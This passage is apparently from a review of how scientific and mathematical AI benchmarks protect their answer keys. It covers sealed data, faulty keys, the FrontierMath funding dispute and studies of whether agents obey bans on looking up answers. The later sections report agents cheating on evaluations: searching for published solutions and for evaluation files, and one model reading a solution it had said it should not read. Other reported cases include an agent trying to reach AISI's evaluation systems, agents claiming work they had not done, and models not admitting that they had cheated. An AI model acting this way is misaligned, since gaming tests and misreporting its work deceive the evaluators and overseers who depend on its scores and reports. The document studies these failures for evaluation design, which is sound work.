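*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which the organizers were stricter. They ran the AI systems themselves. Before that, they tried the candidate problems on several models under an arrangement that kept the companies from storing the text, whereas in the first round they had accepted that Google would keep their test queries for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. They dropped two candidates because a model found published results that led almost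 directly to the answer.

Even so, three of the four systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, had published for a related problem. Some followed his paper line by line without citing it. Schwartz had expected that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. A correct solution could therefore reflect either level of ability. An agent can't copy an unpublished answer directly, but the closer published work comes to that answer, the less the agent has to do. CASP's assessors sort their proteins to account for this, and First Proof could grade its problems similarly.

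Scores rose quickly. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, an academic team's system that combines several models, had solved 9 of the 10 third-round problems, and that GPT-6 Astra had solved 7 on its own.

Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* avoids reference answers by using 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list that were still open in August 2026. An agent has to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other AI systems solved none. There is no answer file to leak, although parts of a solution may still be in the literature. The method works only where a program can check an answer without having the correct one in advance, which no program can do for the mass of a particle.

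### Expert labour and sealed data

Tasks with new true values take a lot of work to create. HEP-Ex-Bench has four tasks, all from one experiment, whereas Faroughy and colleagues estimate that published searches could supply Collider-Bench with at least a hundred tasks. Novák and colleagues write that human experts still have to decide which analyses to include, what should vary between worlds and what a correct analysis must deliver. They also have to write a reference pipeline for every task.

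Most of this work is needed only once per task, since a program can then assemble as many worlds as the evaluator wants. First Proof needs new work for every question. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician comes up with only a few suitable questions a year, and a question can't be used again once it is public. The third round also needed thirty expert reviewers. Sealed worlds are probably worth the initial work for measurements that many agents will attempt over several years, but they are not yet practical for a broad survey of what agents can do across the sciences.

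Outsiders also have to trust data they can't see. Novák and colleagues have released the public worlds and the scoring software, and will score other people's pipelines on request, but they withhold the sealed worlds and the code that builds them. If the true value recorded for a sealed world were wrong, sound analyses would lose points and nobody outside the team could find out why. The expert pipelines offer some protection, because they recover the injected values without bias. But the same team built the worlds and the pipelines, so the same mistake in both could go unnoticed.

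First Proof's approach is easier to check because the organizers posted the encrypted answers before the contest, so anyone could later confirm that the answers were unchanged. After the third round, the organizers released the problems, human solutions, referee reports and logs through *Third Batch* (2026). Novák and colleagues could do something similar by retiring a set of worlds every year and publishing it with its true values. However, a retired set would show how the detector profiles distort the data, and an agent could build those distortions into its pipeline. The evaluators would then have to invent new distortions as well as draw new masses.

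## The case for disclosure

Nobody outside the HEP-Ex-Bench team can check the true values of its sealed worlds, and supporters of disclosure object to every private answer key for the same reason. Researchers normally check a result by repeating the measurement, but without the key they can't rescore an agent, find out why it lost marks or prove that the key is wrong. They have to trust whoever holds the key, which may be a company with a financial interest in the scores.

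On this view, a ban on retrieval can also make a benchmark less useful, because users often want an agent to find a published result. A physicist who needs the Higgs mass as an input should take it from the Particle Data Group's table. An agent that spent a month remeasuring it from public data would be a worse assistant than one that looked it up. This argument is sound for questions that the literature already answers, but looking up a result doesn't show that an agent can make a measurement nobody has made. A designer can test both abilities by scoring them separately.

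The obvious reply is that public answers leak. Supporters of full disclosure would deal with this by continually adding and changing questions.

### Faulty answer keys

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often benchmark tasks are faulty. The paper's system, Auto Benchmark Audit, uses two AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.7. The first downloads a benchmark and converts its tasks to a common format. The second reads each task's instructions, software environment, tests and reference answer, and reports any problems along with the files that show them. A problem is minor if an expert could work around it, and major if it makes the task unsolvable.

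The audit covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found major problems in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The rate of major problems was also 25.7% in the 15 science benchmarks, compared with 13.2% in mathematics and 41.5% in medicine.

An AI auditor makes mistakes too. When human reviewers checked 56 of the major findings, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If 73% held everywhere, roughly a fifth of all tasks would have a real major problem, but the sample came from only 12 prominent benchmarks. The auditor also missed 7 of the 21 problems for which the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had independently proposed fixes.

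When Wang and colleagues dropped the flagged tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. A rise is expected after removing tasks that no agent could solve. The rankings also changed, which is more serious because it means faulty tasks hurt some models more than others.

An outsider can run such an audit only if the tests and reference answers are available. But publishing an answer key doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, has been public since 2020. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reported in December that two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder had found dozens of wrong answers in it. They had tested 12 models on 5,406 of the questions. In 61 of the 69 disputed cases, the models' shared answer was correct.

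### Hiding the answer and hiding the requirements

Faulty instructions, rather than wrong answers, accounted for 69% of the problems that the audit found in science benchmarks. The instructions often left out something an agent needed to know. If the missing information is a convention, a correct analysis can be marked wrong.

Wu's *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks* describes a task in which an agent has to model photosynthesis in a leaf. Plant physiologists can choose among several equations and constants, and the instructions did not specify which ones the reference answer used. Wu's AI assistant tried other scientifically defensible choices, including a different Michaelis constant (the concentration at which an enzyme works at half its maximum speed), and some of them failed the grader badly.

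Wu refused to put the constants in the instructions, because an agent given every equation and number only needs to write code. The better fix was to name the family of models and specify whether the light data referred to light reaching the leaf or light the leaf absorbed. The agent still has to find the equations and constants in the literature, but the task now has a single correct answer. Wu calls this the difference between hiding the answer, as exams do, and hiding the question. Designers should say little but "give the context needed to make the target unique".

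Particle physicists similarly use two definitions of the Z boson's mass. The two values differ by about 34 MeV, much more than the experimental uncertainty of about 2 MeV. If the grader allows an error of 10 MeV and the instructions don't name the definition, an agent can do a flawless analysis and still fail. An agent that copies the published number will match the convention without having to know it, so hiding the convention particularly penalizes honest work.

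Formatting rules can cause the same problem. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues tell designers to state the required answer format. They cite a case in which unstated assumptions about format lowered measured performance by 5.3%.

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) stated every requirement and had no answer to hide. They worked with ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, who proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers. To the best of the scientists' knowledge, nobody had published these studies. In one study, an agent has to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless.

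The agent receives the original paper with its code and data, and must write a follow-up paper. The task specification states what the study must achieve, which files to submit and what conduct is acceptable. For example, every number in the paper must trace back to a log. The agent has open internet access and no time limit, and if it stops early, the evaluators can relaunch it up to five times. GPT-6 Astra then grades the submission four times against a rubric made from the conditions in the specification. A submission passes an item only if at least three of the four gradings agree.

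Nine agents produced 135 submissions. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match its code, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work it hadn't.

The zero is partly due to strict grading, since one failed item disqualifies a paper. In 128 submissions, files or records were missing or inadequate. GPT-6 Astra's submissions passed 98% of the integrity items and 84% of the rest, though the model graded its own work and may have been lenient. Still, the agents knew all the requirements and could not meet them all, so disclosure did not make the tasks easy. This could change if developers train models on the published rubrics.

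### FrontierMath and the holder of the key

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, up from a previous best of 2%. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

In January 2025, Epoch AI reported in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was still finalizing as a holdout set. For those, OpenAI would receive only the problem statements. Epoch had needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about it.

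Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted mistakes, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. In the forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one commenter wanted a written, legally binding commitment because breaking it would be legally riskier.

The complaint doesn't depend on whether OpenAI misused the solutions. Other companies did not have them, and outsiders could not check what OpenAI had done with them. The holdout set allows a partial check, because a model that had learned the other solutions should do worse on these 50. But only a large effect would be visible. If a model's true success rate is 60%, its score on 50 problems has a standard deviation of

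$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.07,$$

or 7 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be chance.

FrontierMath also had a faulty answer key. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark. By then companies had been citing FrontierMath scores for about a year and a half. Few outsiders could have found the errors, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists only 12 of the remaining 338 problems as public.

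OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, and its models now solve nearly all of the hardest tier. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 98% for the model on the corrected Tier 4. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (2026) that Epoch considers the tier saturated, meaning scores are too high for the tier to be of much further use. OpenAI's access is a weak explanation for the high score, since GPT-6 Astra also solved most of the new problems in First Proof's third round. The dispute is now useful mainly as a lesson in how to set up a benchmark.

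Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* describes a newer benchmark of unsolved problems with public prompts, funded by Schmidt Sciences. It has no answer key, because a program checks whether a proposed solution works. Epoch charges for access to these programs but promises to grant it uniformly and never exclusively. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that models may search the web. Epoch removes a problem once somebody has solved it.

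### Private questions with a public design

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, defend secrecy for only part of a benchmark. They separate its *content* from its *design*. The content is the questions, the answers, the rule for deciding whether a response matches, and the formula that combines the results into a score. The design is what the benchmark is supposed to measure, with the evidence that it does so. They recommend keeping the content private and changing it regularly, while publishing the whole design. Five examples show how widely current practice varies:

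| Benchmark | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|
| HELM, Stanford's collection of language-model tests | Public, apart from some medical items | Public |
| Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous models | New prompts from users, with a public ranking formula | Mostly public |
| NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test | Private | Published protocols and detailed reports |
| SAT, a US college admissions test | Private while in use | Published specifications and validation studies |
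| SEAL, leaderboards run by the data company Scale AI | Private | General method public, details hidden |

They argue for keeping content private mainly because models might memorize it if it were public. They add that AI benchmarks need stricter secrecy than the SAT, because testing a commercial model means sending the questions to its developer, who may store them.

They also review economic models of how people respond to a test. In one by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, an evaluator hides how much each part of the test counts. Suppose a developer can divide 10 units of effort between accuracy and safety, and each unit earns one point in its category. If accuracy is known to count for 80% of the score and safety for 20%, the developer will put everything into accuracy and score 8. Now suppose the evaluator will flip a coin to decide which category gets the 80%. Putting everything into one category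 earns 8 or 2, which averages 5. An even split always earns

$$0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 5 = 5,$$

so a developer who dislikes risk will work on both. Ederer and colleagues prove that such a scheme can beat the best transparent one if developers are risk-averse and know more than the evaluator about their own strengths.

Other results support disclosure. Ghalme and colleagues define a "price of opacity" and show that hiding a decision rule can make its decisions less accurate, especially if the evaluator doesn't know what people believe the rule to be. Bechavod and colleagues find that groups who pool what they know about a hidden rule can gain an advantage over others. A large company could gain a similar advantage by submitting many models. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result.

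Truong and colleagues use these models as analogies. The models support some secrecy in principle, but a designer can't use them to decide how much of a particular benchmark to hide.

The split between content and design is harder to apply to scientific tasks. Truong and colleagues want to hide scoring thresholds, but elsewhere they call for transparent scoring criteria. In a measurement, the required precision is part of the question, since an agent must know whether an error of 1 GeV is acceptable to decide how much calibration to do. Wu's rule of keeping the value private but publishing the definition, units and tolerance seems better here.

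Publishing a benchmark's design leaves open who should hold its private content. Scale AI sells training data to AI developers and also ranks their models, so its test questions may resemble the data its clients have bought. Companies and agencies trust NIST's face recognition results largely because NIST has no commercial stake in the technology.

### Publishing one of several valid answers

*How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers Away?* (Ishida et al., 2025) proposes a public answer key that doesn't fully reveal the answers. The designer gives each question several valid answers and publishes one of them, picked at random.

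For example, the designer could change "What is 3 times 6?" to "Work out 3 times 6, then add either 1 or 2." Both 19 and 20 are valid, and the designer flips a coin to decide which to publish. If the published answer is 20, someone who reads the key can't tell whether the product is 18 or 19. An agent that knows the product still has to guess which answer the designer published. It will be right half the time whichever it picks, because the coin flip doesn't depend on its choice.

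With two valid answers per question, an honest agent therefore has an expected ceiling of 50%. If it can solve a fraction $a$ of the questions, its expected score is $a/2$, so the evaluator can double the score to estimate its ability. Now suppose an agent has seen the key for a fraction $c$ of the questions and can solve all the others. Its expected score is

$$c + \frac{1-c}{2} = \frac{1+c}{2}.$$

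A score of 60% would suggest that the agent had seen a fifth of the key. For a perfect honest solver on $n$ questions, the standard deviation of the score is $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, which is 5 percentage points for 100 questions and 1.6 for 1,000. A score of 60% is therefore suspicious on 100 questions and nearly conclusive on 1,000.

The test is less sensitive for weaker agents. An agent that can solve 40% of the questions without the key has an expected score of 20%, and it would have to see more than 37% of the key for its expected score to pass the ceiling. Ishida and colleagues report that the method detected contamination across a range of benchmarks, models and training methods.

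Randomizing the answer key can't do much for a benchmark built on published measurements. The Higgs boson has only one mass, so the designer would have to add an artificial step, such as "add either 5 or 10 GeV". An agent that copied 125 GeV from the Particle Data Group and followed this instruction would score 50%, the same as an agent that did the analysis. A score above that ceiling exposes agents that have seen the benchmark's key, but not those that found the result in the literature. The method also suits histograms and written explanations poorly, because they have no short list of valid answers. It works best for questions with short answers that the designer made up.

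### Checking a key that stays private

Some benchmarks restrict access to their answers and also keep some questions private. *QuArch* (2025), a test of knowledge about computer architecture, requires users to agree not to grade with any AI service that might train on the answers. The solutions stay encrypted on disk. To appear on the leaderboard, researchers must also submit their model for testing on questions that nobody outside the team has seen. A model that does much better on the released questions than on the private ones has probably trained on the released ones.

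*M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, keeps all its scored items private. Its designers describe how they write the items, and they plan to publish ten to twenty unused examples per language so that another team could build a comparable test. They argue that readers can trust the scores because professional annotators have validated the AI judges. That validation is evidence that the grading is sound, but the hidden items could still contain errors, as FrontierMath's did.

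An independent auditor could check the items without publishing them, as Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) suggested in *TRUCE*. Automated auditing makes this much cheaper. An outside body could run a system like Auto Benchmark Audit on a private key, have experts review the findings, and publish only the error rate and the number of corrections. Stewart (2026) announced Epoch's benchmark auditing initiative in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

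Evaluators can also release transcripts, but these can leak the questions as well as the answers. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes a study that deliberately stored no question text from an access-restricted benchmark. Before releasing the models' reasoning, the researchers scanned it for phrases from the questions and found 5,669 matches in 198 files, because the reasoning restated the questions. They made the derived data public and limited the raw transcripts to people with access to the benchmark.

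Designers who retire a test after using it can publish everything, as First Proof does. Its next set of problems is due in January 2027.

Early disclosure would do less harm to a benchmark like Collider-Bench, because an agent can already find most of the values in the source papers. Its designers could give the answer key, with the source of each value, to any researcher who asks, so that others can correct mistakes. They should still keep the key off the open web, since one file with every answer is easier to find and copy than numbers in several papers.

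## Whether agents obey a ban on looking up answers

Leaving the literature open works only if agents follow the rule against copying, or if the evaluator catches those that don't. If agents reliably follow the rule, masks and network filters make a test less realistic for little benefit. In ReplicationBench, some agents scored much higher with unmasked papers despite a ban on copying, while the newest ones did not. Larger studies, mostly in cybersecurity but one in laboratory science, have since recorded what agents do when they can reach a forbidden answer.

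### A rule to stop on exposure

Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, asked agents to predict the results of real experiments. Each task describes a set of experiments, and the agent has to rank them by a measured outcome. In one task, 13 versions of a chemical reaction differ only in an additive, and the agent orders them by how much product they yield. The score is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. For $n$ experiments without ties it is

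$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (r_i - \hat{r}_i)^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where $r_i$ is the measured rank of experiment $i$ and $\hat{r}_i$ is the agent's. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0. An agent that ranks four reactions and swaps only the first two scores 0.8.

The benchmark has 100 public tasks and 16 private tasks from unpublished experiments. The public tasks come from 85 papers that Nature Portfolio journals published between January 2025 and August 2026. The agent has eight hours and a graphics processor. It also has open internet access, so it could in principle find the results behind every public task.

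Tu and colleagues made this harder by shuffling the experiments, giving them anonymous labels and leaving out the name of the source paper. The grader runs in a separate container without a network connection. The other safeguards depend on the agent's cooperation. The instructions forbid it to use the original study or the results of similar experiments, whether it finds them online or remembers them. It must disclose any results it recalls, and search and download only through tools that record requests but don't block them. If a permitted search turns up a forbidden result, the agent must stop work and note what happened.

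Thirteen configurations, each a model with particular agent software and an effort setting, attempted every public task once. Of these 1,300 runs, 1,155 produced a ranking that Tu and colleagues could score, and most of the others ended in safety refusals. The records show several kinds of contact with forbidden material:

- A program searched the tool outputs for the source paper's title or identifiers and flagged 110 of the 1,300 runs. A flag means that a tool returned an identifier, not that the agent read the paper. No agent requested a source paper by its DOI, the standard identifier for a published article.
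- In almost a quarter of the scored runs, the agent sent at least one request outside the recorded tools, most often to download software.
- In 42% of the scored runs, the agent's report disclosed that it had recalled some results. In 42 runs, the report identified the source study.

The agents broke the rule when they made requests outside the recorded tools, though probably not to find answers. The rule required the disclosures. There is also some evidence that agents followed the rule when they gained nothing by it. In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra made five more attempts at each of 29 tasks and stopped under the exposure rule in 20 of the 145 runs. Six of those 20 runs produced no usable ranking. Astra also excluded terms from a quarter or more of its search queries, most often the disease, material or type of reaction in the task. This kept pages about the application under study out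 of its results, and Astra may have done it to avoid the source paper.

### Whether exposure raised the scores

Tu and colleagues compared the flagged runs with unflagged runs of the same configuration, after adjusting for how well other configurations did on each task. Flagged runs scored 0.053 higher on average, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.112. The interval just excludes zero, but a permutation test, which reshuffles the flags to see how often chance alone produces a difference this large, gave P = 0.094. This is weak evidence of an advantage, and most of it comes from two configurations, Claude Opus 5 and ByteDance's Doubao.

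A small average difference could still hide a few complete copies. A copied ranking would score close to 1, while the average submission scores about 0.33, so each copy would gain about 0.67. If copying explained the whole difference, the share of flagged runs with a copied answer would be

$$\frac{0.053}{0.67} \approx 8\%,$$

or about 8 of the 101 flagged runs that had a score. At the upper end of the interval it would be 17. Eight flagged runs did score above 0.9, but all of them were on tasks with at most 14 experiments, where a high score is easier to reach without copying. The comparison therefore makes widespread copying in the flagged runs unlikely but can't rule out a handful of cases.

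The detector would also miss a news story or review article that reported the results without the paper's title or an identifier. The low scores are more reassuring because they don't depend on a detector. The best configuration averaged 0.478 on the public tasks, and agents that routinely looked up the answers would have scored much higher.

It is less clear that the ban stopped agents from looking for answers. Anonymous tasks are hard to trace to a paper, so some agents may have searched for the results and failed to find them. Running the tasks without the ban would have separated the two explanations, but Tu and colleagues did not do this. They also did not penalize exposure. A flag never changed a score, and a run that stopped under the rule still counted if it had submitted a ranking.

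### What the private tasks add

Agents had no answers to find or remember for the 16 private tasks. Twelve of the 13 configurations still ranked the experiments better than chance, so they have some ability to predict results. The 11 configurations with scores on at least 11 of these tasks averaged about 0.33 on the private tasks and 0.32 on the public ones.

Lookups could still have raised the public scores, because Tu and colleagues chose the public and private tasks differently. They chose the public tasks partly by difficulty, judged mainly from GPT-6 Astra's scores in a pilot, and used no model scores to choose the private ones. If the selection removed easy tasks, it would have lowered the public scores and could have hidden a gain from lookups.

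The private tasks also cover different subjects. Half are about variants of one kind of antibody fragment, and none are in medicine. There are so few tasks that each one has a large effect on the average. Every configuration scored at least 0.89 when ranking electrolytes by conductivity, but the average score was −0.35 for ranking similar solutions by the range of voltages they can withstand. Safety filters also stopped some models on the biology tasks, so the configurations were not all scored on the same tasks. GPT-6 Astra at medium effort fell from 0.43 on the public tasks to 0.30 on the private ones, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8 rose from 0.23 to 0.39, but the private scores are too uncertain to interpret either change.

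Even a well-matched set of private tasks would show only whether forbidden information raised the public scores, not whether agents had tried to get it.

### Stricter wording

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, measured the effect of a ban on looking up answers by running the same tasks with and without it. The 23 medium-difficulty tasks came from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which an agent has to find a secret string called a flag. The puzzles are from past competitions, and many have published solutions. The agents had web search both with and without the ban.

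Each of 22 models attempted every task under three prompts. The first did not mention cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to look for the flag or solution online or in the evaluation's files. The strict prompt listed the forbidden actions and warned that the evaluation was monitored and that any breach meant automatic failure. Kouremetis and colleagues audited all 1,518 transcripts, then dropped 23 standard-prompt transcripts in which one model had hardly acted.

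| | No rule | Standard rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passing runs that involved cheating | 78 of 210 | 30 of 204 | 11 of 185 |
| Runs with a search for published solutions | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Runs with a search of the evaluation's own files or settings | 15 | 29 | 20 |
| Tasks solved without cheating, average per model | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

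Unlike the other two rates, the 33.0% does not measure disobedience, because the agents it covers had search tools and no instruction against using them to find a solution. Agents solved at least as many tasks honestly with the ban as without it. The ban discouraged web searches much more than searches of the evaluation's own files.

The rules affected some models much more than others. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted to cheat on 65% of the tasks with no rule, 9% with the standard rule and none with the strict one. Grok 4.20's rate fell only from 52% to 44% under the strict rule. Sixteen of the 22 models still tried to cheat at least once under the strict rule. Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship between a model's ability and its tendency to cheat, so an evaluator can't assume that the next, stronger model will follow the same rule.

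In a few cases, attempts or successes rose after the researchers added a rule. Gemini 3 Flash went from 7 tasks with an attempt to 16 under the standard rule, then to none under the strict one. In a blog version of the paper, Kouremetis (2026) writes that the prompts backfired on four models. The paper itself is more cautious, and rightly so, because each model attempted each task only once per prompt. Even when neither of two runs involved cheating, a task's result changed between prompts 18.9% of the time. If gains and losses are equally likely, the difference in passes between two sets of 23 runs has a standard deviation of

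$$\sqrt{23 \times 0.189} \approx 2.1,$$

so a difference of up to 4 tasks could easily be chance. Gemini's rise of 9 is larger, and this estimate is based on passes rather than attempts to cheat. But the rise coincided with unusually long sessions, and it was no longer significant after a correction for the number of models compared. The experiment does not establish that a ban can make cheating more common.

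The strict prompt changed several things at once, so it is also unclear whether the list of forbidden actions, the monitoring or the threatened failure made the difference. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark of opportunities for agents to cheat, gives some reason to doubt that suspecting a test is enough to stop agents from cheating. Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated at a rate of 74.6%, compared with 62.3% for the others. However, an unusually obvious shortcut could have prompted both the suspicion and the cheating.

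### Bans are weakest when honest work fails

In Dreadnode's experiment, three of the 23 tasks were never solved honestly by any agent under the strict rule. Agents tried to cheat in 43 runs under that rule, and 16 of those runs were on these three tasks. They tried to cheat in about 24% of runs on the three tasks and 6% of runs on the other twenty.

In one transcript, Qwen 3.6 Plus worked on a puzzle for about 145 messages without success, then found a published solution and wrote that it should not read it. About 80 messages later, still without its own answer, it opened the solution and used it. Kouremetis and colleagues found seven runs under the strict rule in which an agent referred to the ban and then broke it.

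*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a more extreme case. A setup error had made one task impossible, and the agent tried so persistently to get around the task that it attempted to reach the institute's evaluation systems from an outside service and set off a security alert.

Scientific reproduction tasks are often long, and honest attempts at them often fail. In Collider-Bench, some agents copied published values after their own simulations selected no events. A ban that works on short, solvable tasks may therefore work less well on the long, difficult ones that scientific benchmarks most need to protect.

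Strongly worded instructions can sometimes reduce cheating even on impossible tasks. Kouremetis and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks altered so that no honest solution can pass the tests. Stricter instructions cut cheating on these tasks from over 85% to as low as 1%. Every pass is a breach, so cheating can be counted without interpreting transcripts.

### Reviews of ordinary evaluation logs

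CAISI, the centre at NIST, looked for cheating in logs it had collected for other purposes. Several language models reviewed each transcript, using the task's score and intended solution as context. According to CAISI, each model rated its confidence in a finding from 1 to 10, and the results include findings with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked each case of successful cheating.

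On Cybench, CAISI found that agents succeeded by using online solutions in at least 0.3% of the logs. It describes four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. On SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark, the rate was at least 0.1%. Five models attempted 498 tasks each, and o3 twice copied a fix from a newer version of the program. Unsuccessful attempts to pass tasks in unintended ways were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag, and none ever guessed correctly.

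These numbers are weak evidence of whether agents obey a ban, because the Cybench prompt did not forbid looking up solutions. CAISI noticed the omission during the review and has since rewritten several prompts. It advises evaluators to state all the rules they intend to enforce, and no others, in a clearly labelled block without hints about the solution.

A rule can also be too broad. On CVE-Bench, where agents exploit known software flaws, an earlier prompt barred them from looking up any more information about the flaw. CAISI considered it reasonable for an agent to download the program's source code, as a human researcher would, so the new rule allows this but still forbids looking up detailed analyses and ready-made exploits. A similar rule for a physics task could let an agent read the source paper for definitions and methods but forbid it to use any published value of the quantity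 it must measure. The rule should also cover borderline material such as cutflows, since Collider-Bench's instructions are unclear about them.

CAISI recommends enforcing the rules as well as stating them. If breaches are rare, an evaluator can find and discard them after the run. If they are common, an automatic judge can mark them as failures during scoring. Clearer rules also made CAISI's own reviews more accurate, with fewer false alarms.

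### How reliable the auditors are

All of these rates depend on a person or, more often, a model reading transcripts correctly. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) compared AI auditors with human graders on several benchmarks. One of the flaws they looked for was access to the correct answer. GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the cases that people had identified and correctly cleared 84% of the other transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42% and correctly cleared 95%.

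If an agent gets access to the answer in a share $p$ of its runs, and an auditor catches a share $s$ of these and clears a share $c$ of the rest, the share it flags is

$$f = s\,p + (1 - c)(1 - p).$$

If $p$ is 1%, GPT-5.4 would flag 16.5% of the runs and Sonnet 5.4%, and nearly all the flags would be false alarms. If $p$ is 30%, they would flag 32% and 16%. Without human checks, two evaluators could therefore report very different rates from the same transcripts. Checking the flagged runs removes false alarms but doesn't recover the cases the auditor missed, which is why CAISI and AISI describe their rates as lower bounds.

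Mohl and colleagues' figures may not carry over to other audits. Their definition of access also covers apparent memorization and prompts that give away too much. The auditors flagged almost every CVE-Bench transcript, probably because looking for hidden information is part of the task. In the final test, the human graders could see the auditors' findings, which could have made the graders agree with them more often. Kouremetis and colleagues did not measure their AI judge's accuracy separately, but they noticed that it missed signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added a pattern search and human review. Long transcripts are normal in science, and the scored runs in *Science Prediction Universe* average almost 200 tool calls.

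Some cases are easy to judge because the transcript contains both the instruction and the breach. In CORE-Bench, agents have to reproduce published research from its code. The instructions for one task were to run three programs and report the labels of two lines on the final plot. GPT-5.4 found the labels in the plotting code and never ran the programs, though it later remarked that the task required running them.

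Recall is much harder to judge. In one CVE-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.6 used a program's built-in secret key, which had appeared in neither the prompt nor any tool output. The only clue was the model's comment that the key "is known". Both the AI auditors and the human grader called this a possible violation, not a clear one. A physics agent that remembers the Higgs boson's mass, 125 GeV, may use it without leaving any such comment.

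Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, though AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. This makes the 42% disclosure rate in *Science Prediction Universe* hard to interpret, because some agents may have used a remembered result without realizing it, and others may have noticed but not reported it.

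An audit can also miss sources that the logs don't cover. If an agent's program downloads a file and uses it without printing it, the transcript contains the program but not the file's contents. Tu and colleagues' audited search service did not record requests that agents sent by other routes, although the full transcript still contained the commands. Like Collider-Bench's judge, an auditor may also not notice that an agent tuned its analysis towards a published value.

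### Why the rates differ so much

The studies define and count cheating in different ways, so their headline rates are not directly comparable:

| Study | Explicit ban on lookups | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Cybench | No | A pass obtained from an online solution | At least 0.3% of logs |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no rule | No | Any attempt to cheat | 33.0% of runs |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, strict rule | Yes | Any attempt to cheat | 8.5% of runs |
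| Tu and colleagues, public tasks | Yes | A tool output that identifies the source paper | 8.5% of runs |

The two rates match at 8.5% only by coincidence. An agent could trigger Tu and colleagues' detector by accident during a permitted search, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues counted deliberate actions.

The first two rows both concern Cybench, but one rate is about a hundred times the other. Part of the gap arises because Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search for a published solution as a breach, even if it returned nothing. Counting only their passing runs lowers the rate without a rule from 33% to about 15% (78 of 506), still far above CAISI's 0.3%. Default instructions against cheating, which Kouremetis and colleagues suggest other evaluations may have included, can't explain CAISI's low rate because its Cybench prompt had no such rule.

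Differences in the tools and models are more likely explanations. Kouremetis and colleagues gave agents dedicated search tools, while the agents in CAISI's examples reached the web by writing commands or code. CAISI's logs also come from older models, and only the two most capable of these succeeded with an online solution. The definition of a tainted pass may matter too, because Kouremetis and colleagues excluded a pass from the honest total if the run contained any sign of cheating, even if the agent might have solved the task without cheating.

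Results for a single model vary almost as widely. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat on 57% of Dreadnode's tasks with no rule, 30% with the standard rule and 9% with the strict one. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for the same model in AISI's tests, which used different tasks and rules. A cheating rate therefore depends on the prompt, tools and tasks as well as the model.

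On present evidence, a clear ban is worth including in any benchmark with open sources, because it is easy to add and prevents most lookups. It is not dependable enough to be the only protection. The results from *Science Prediction Universe* are encouraging, but its tasks were anonymous, which made the source papers hard to find. A benchmark that gives the agent the source paper, as Collider-Bench does, depends much more on the agent obeying the ban.

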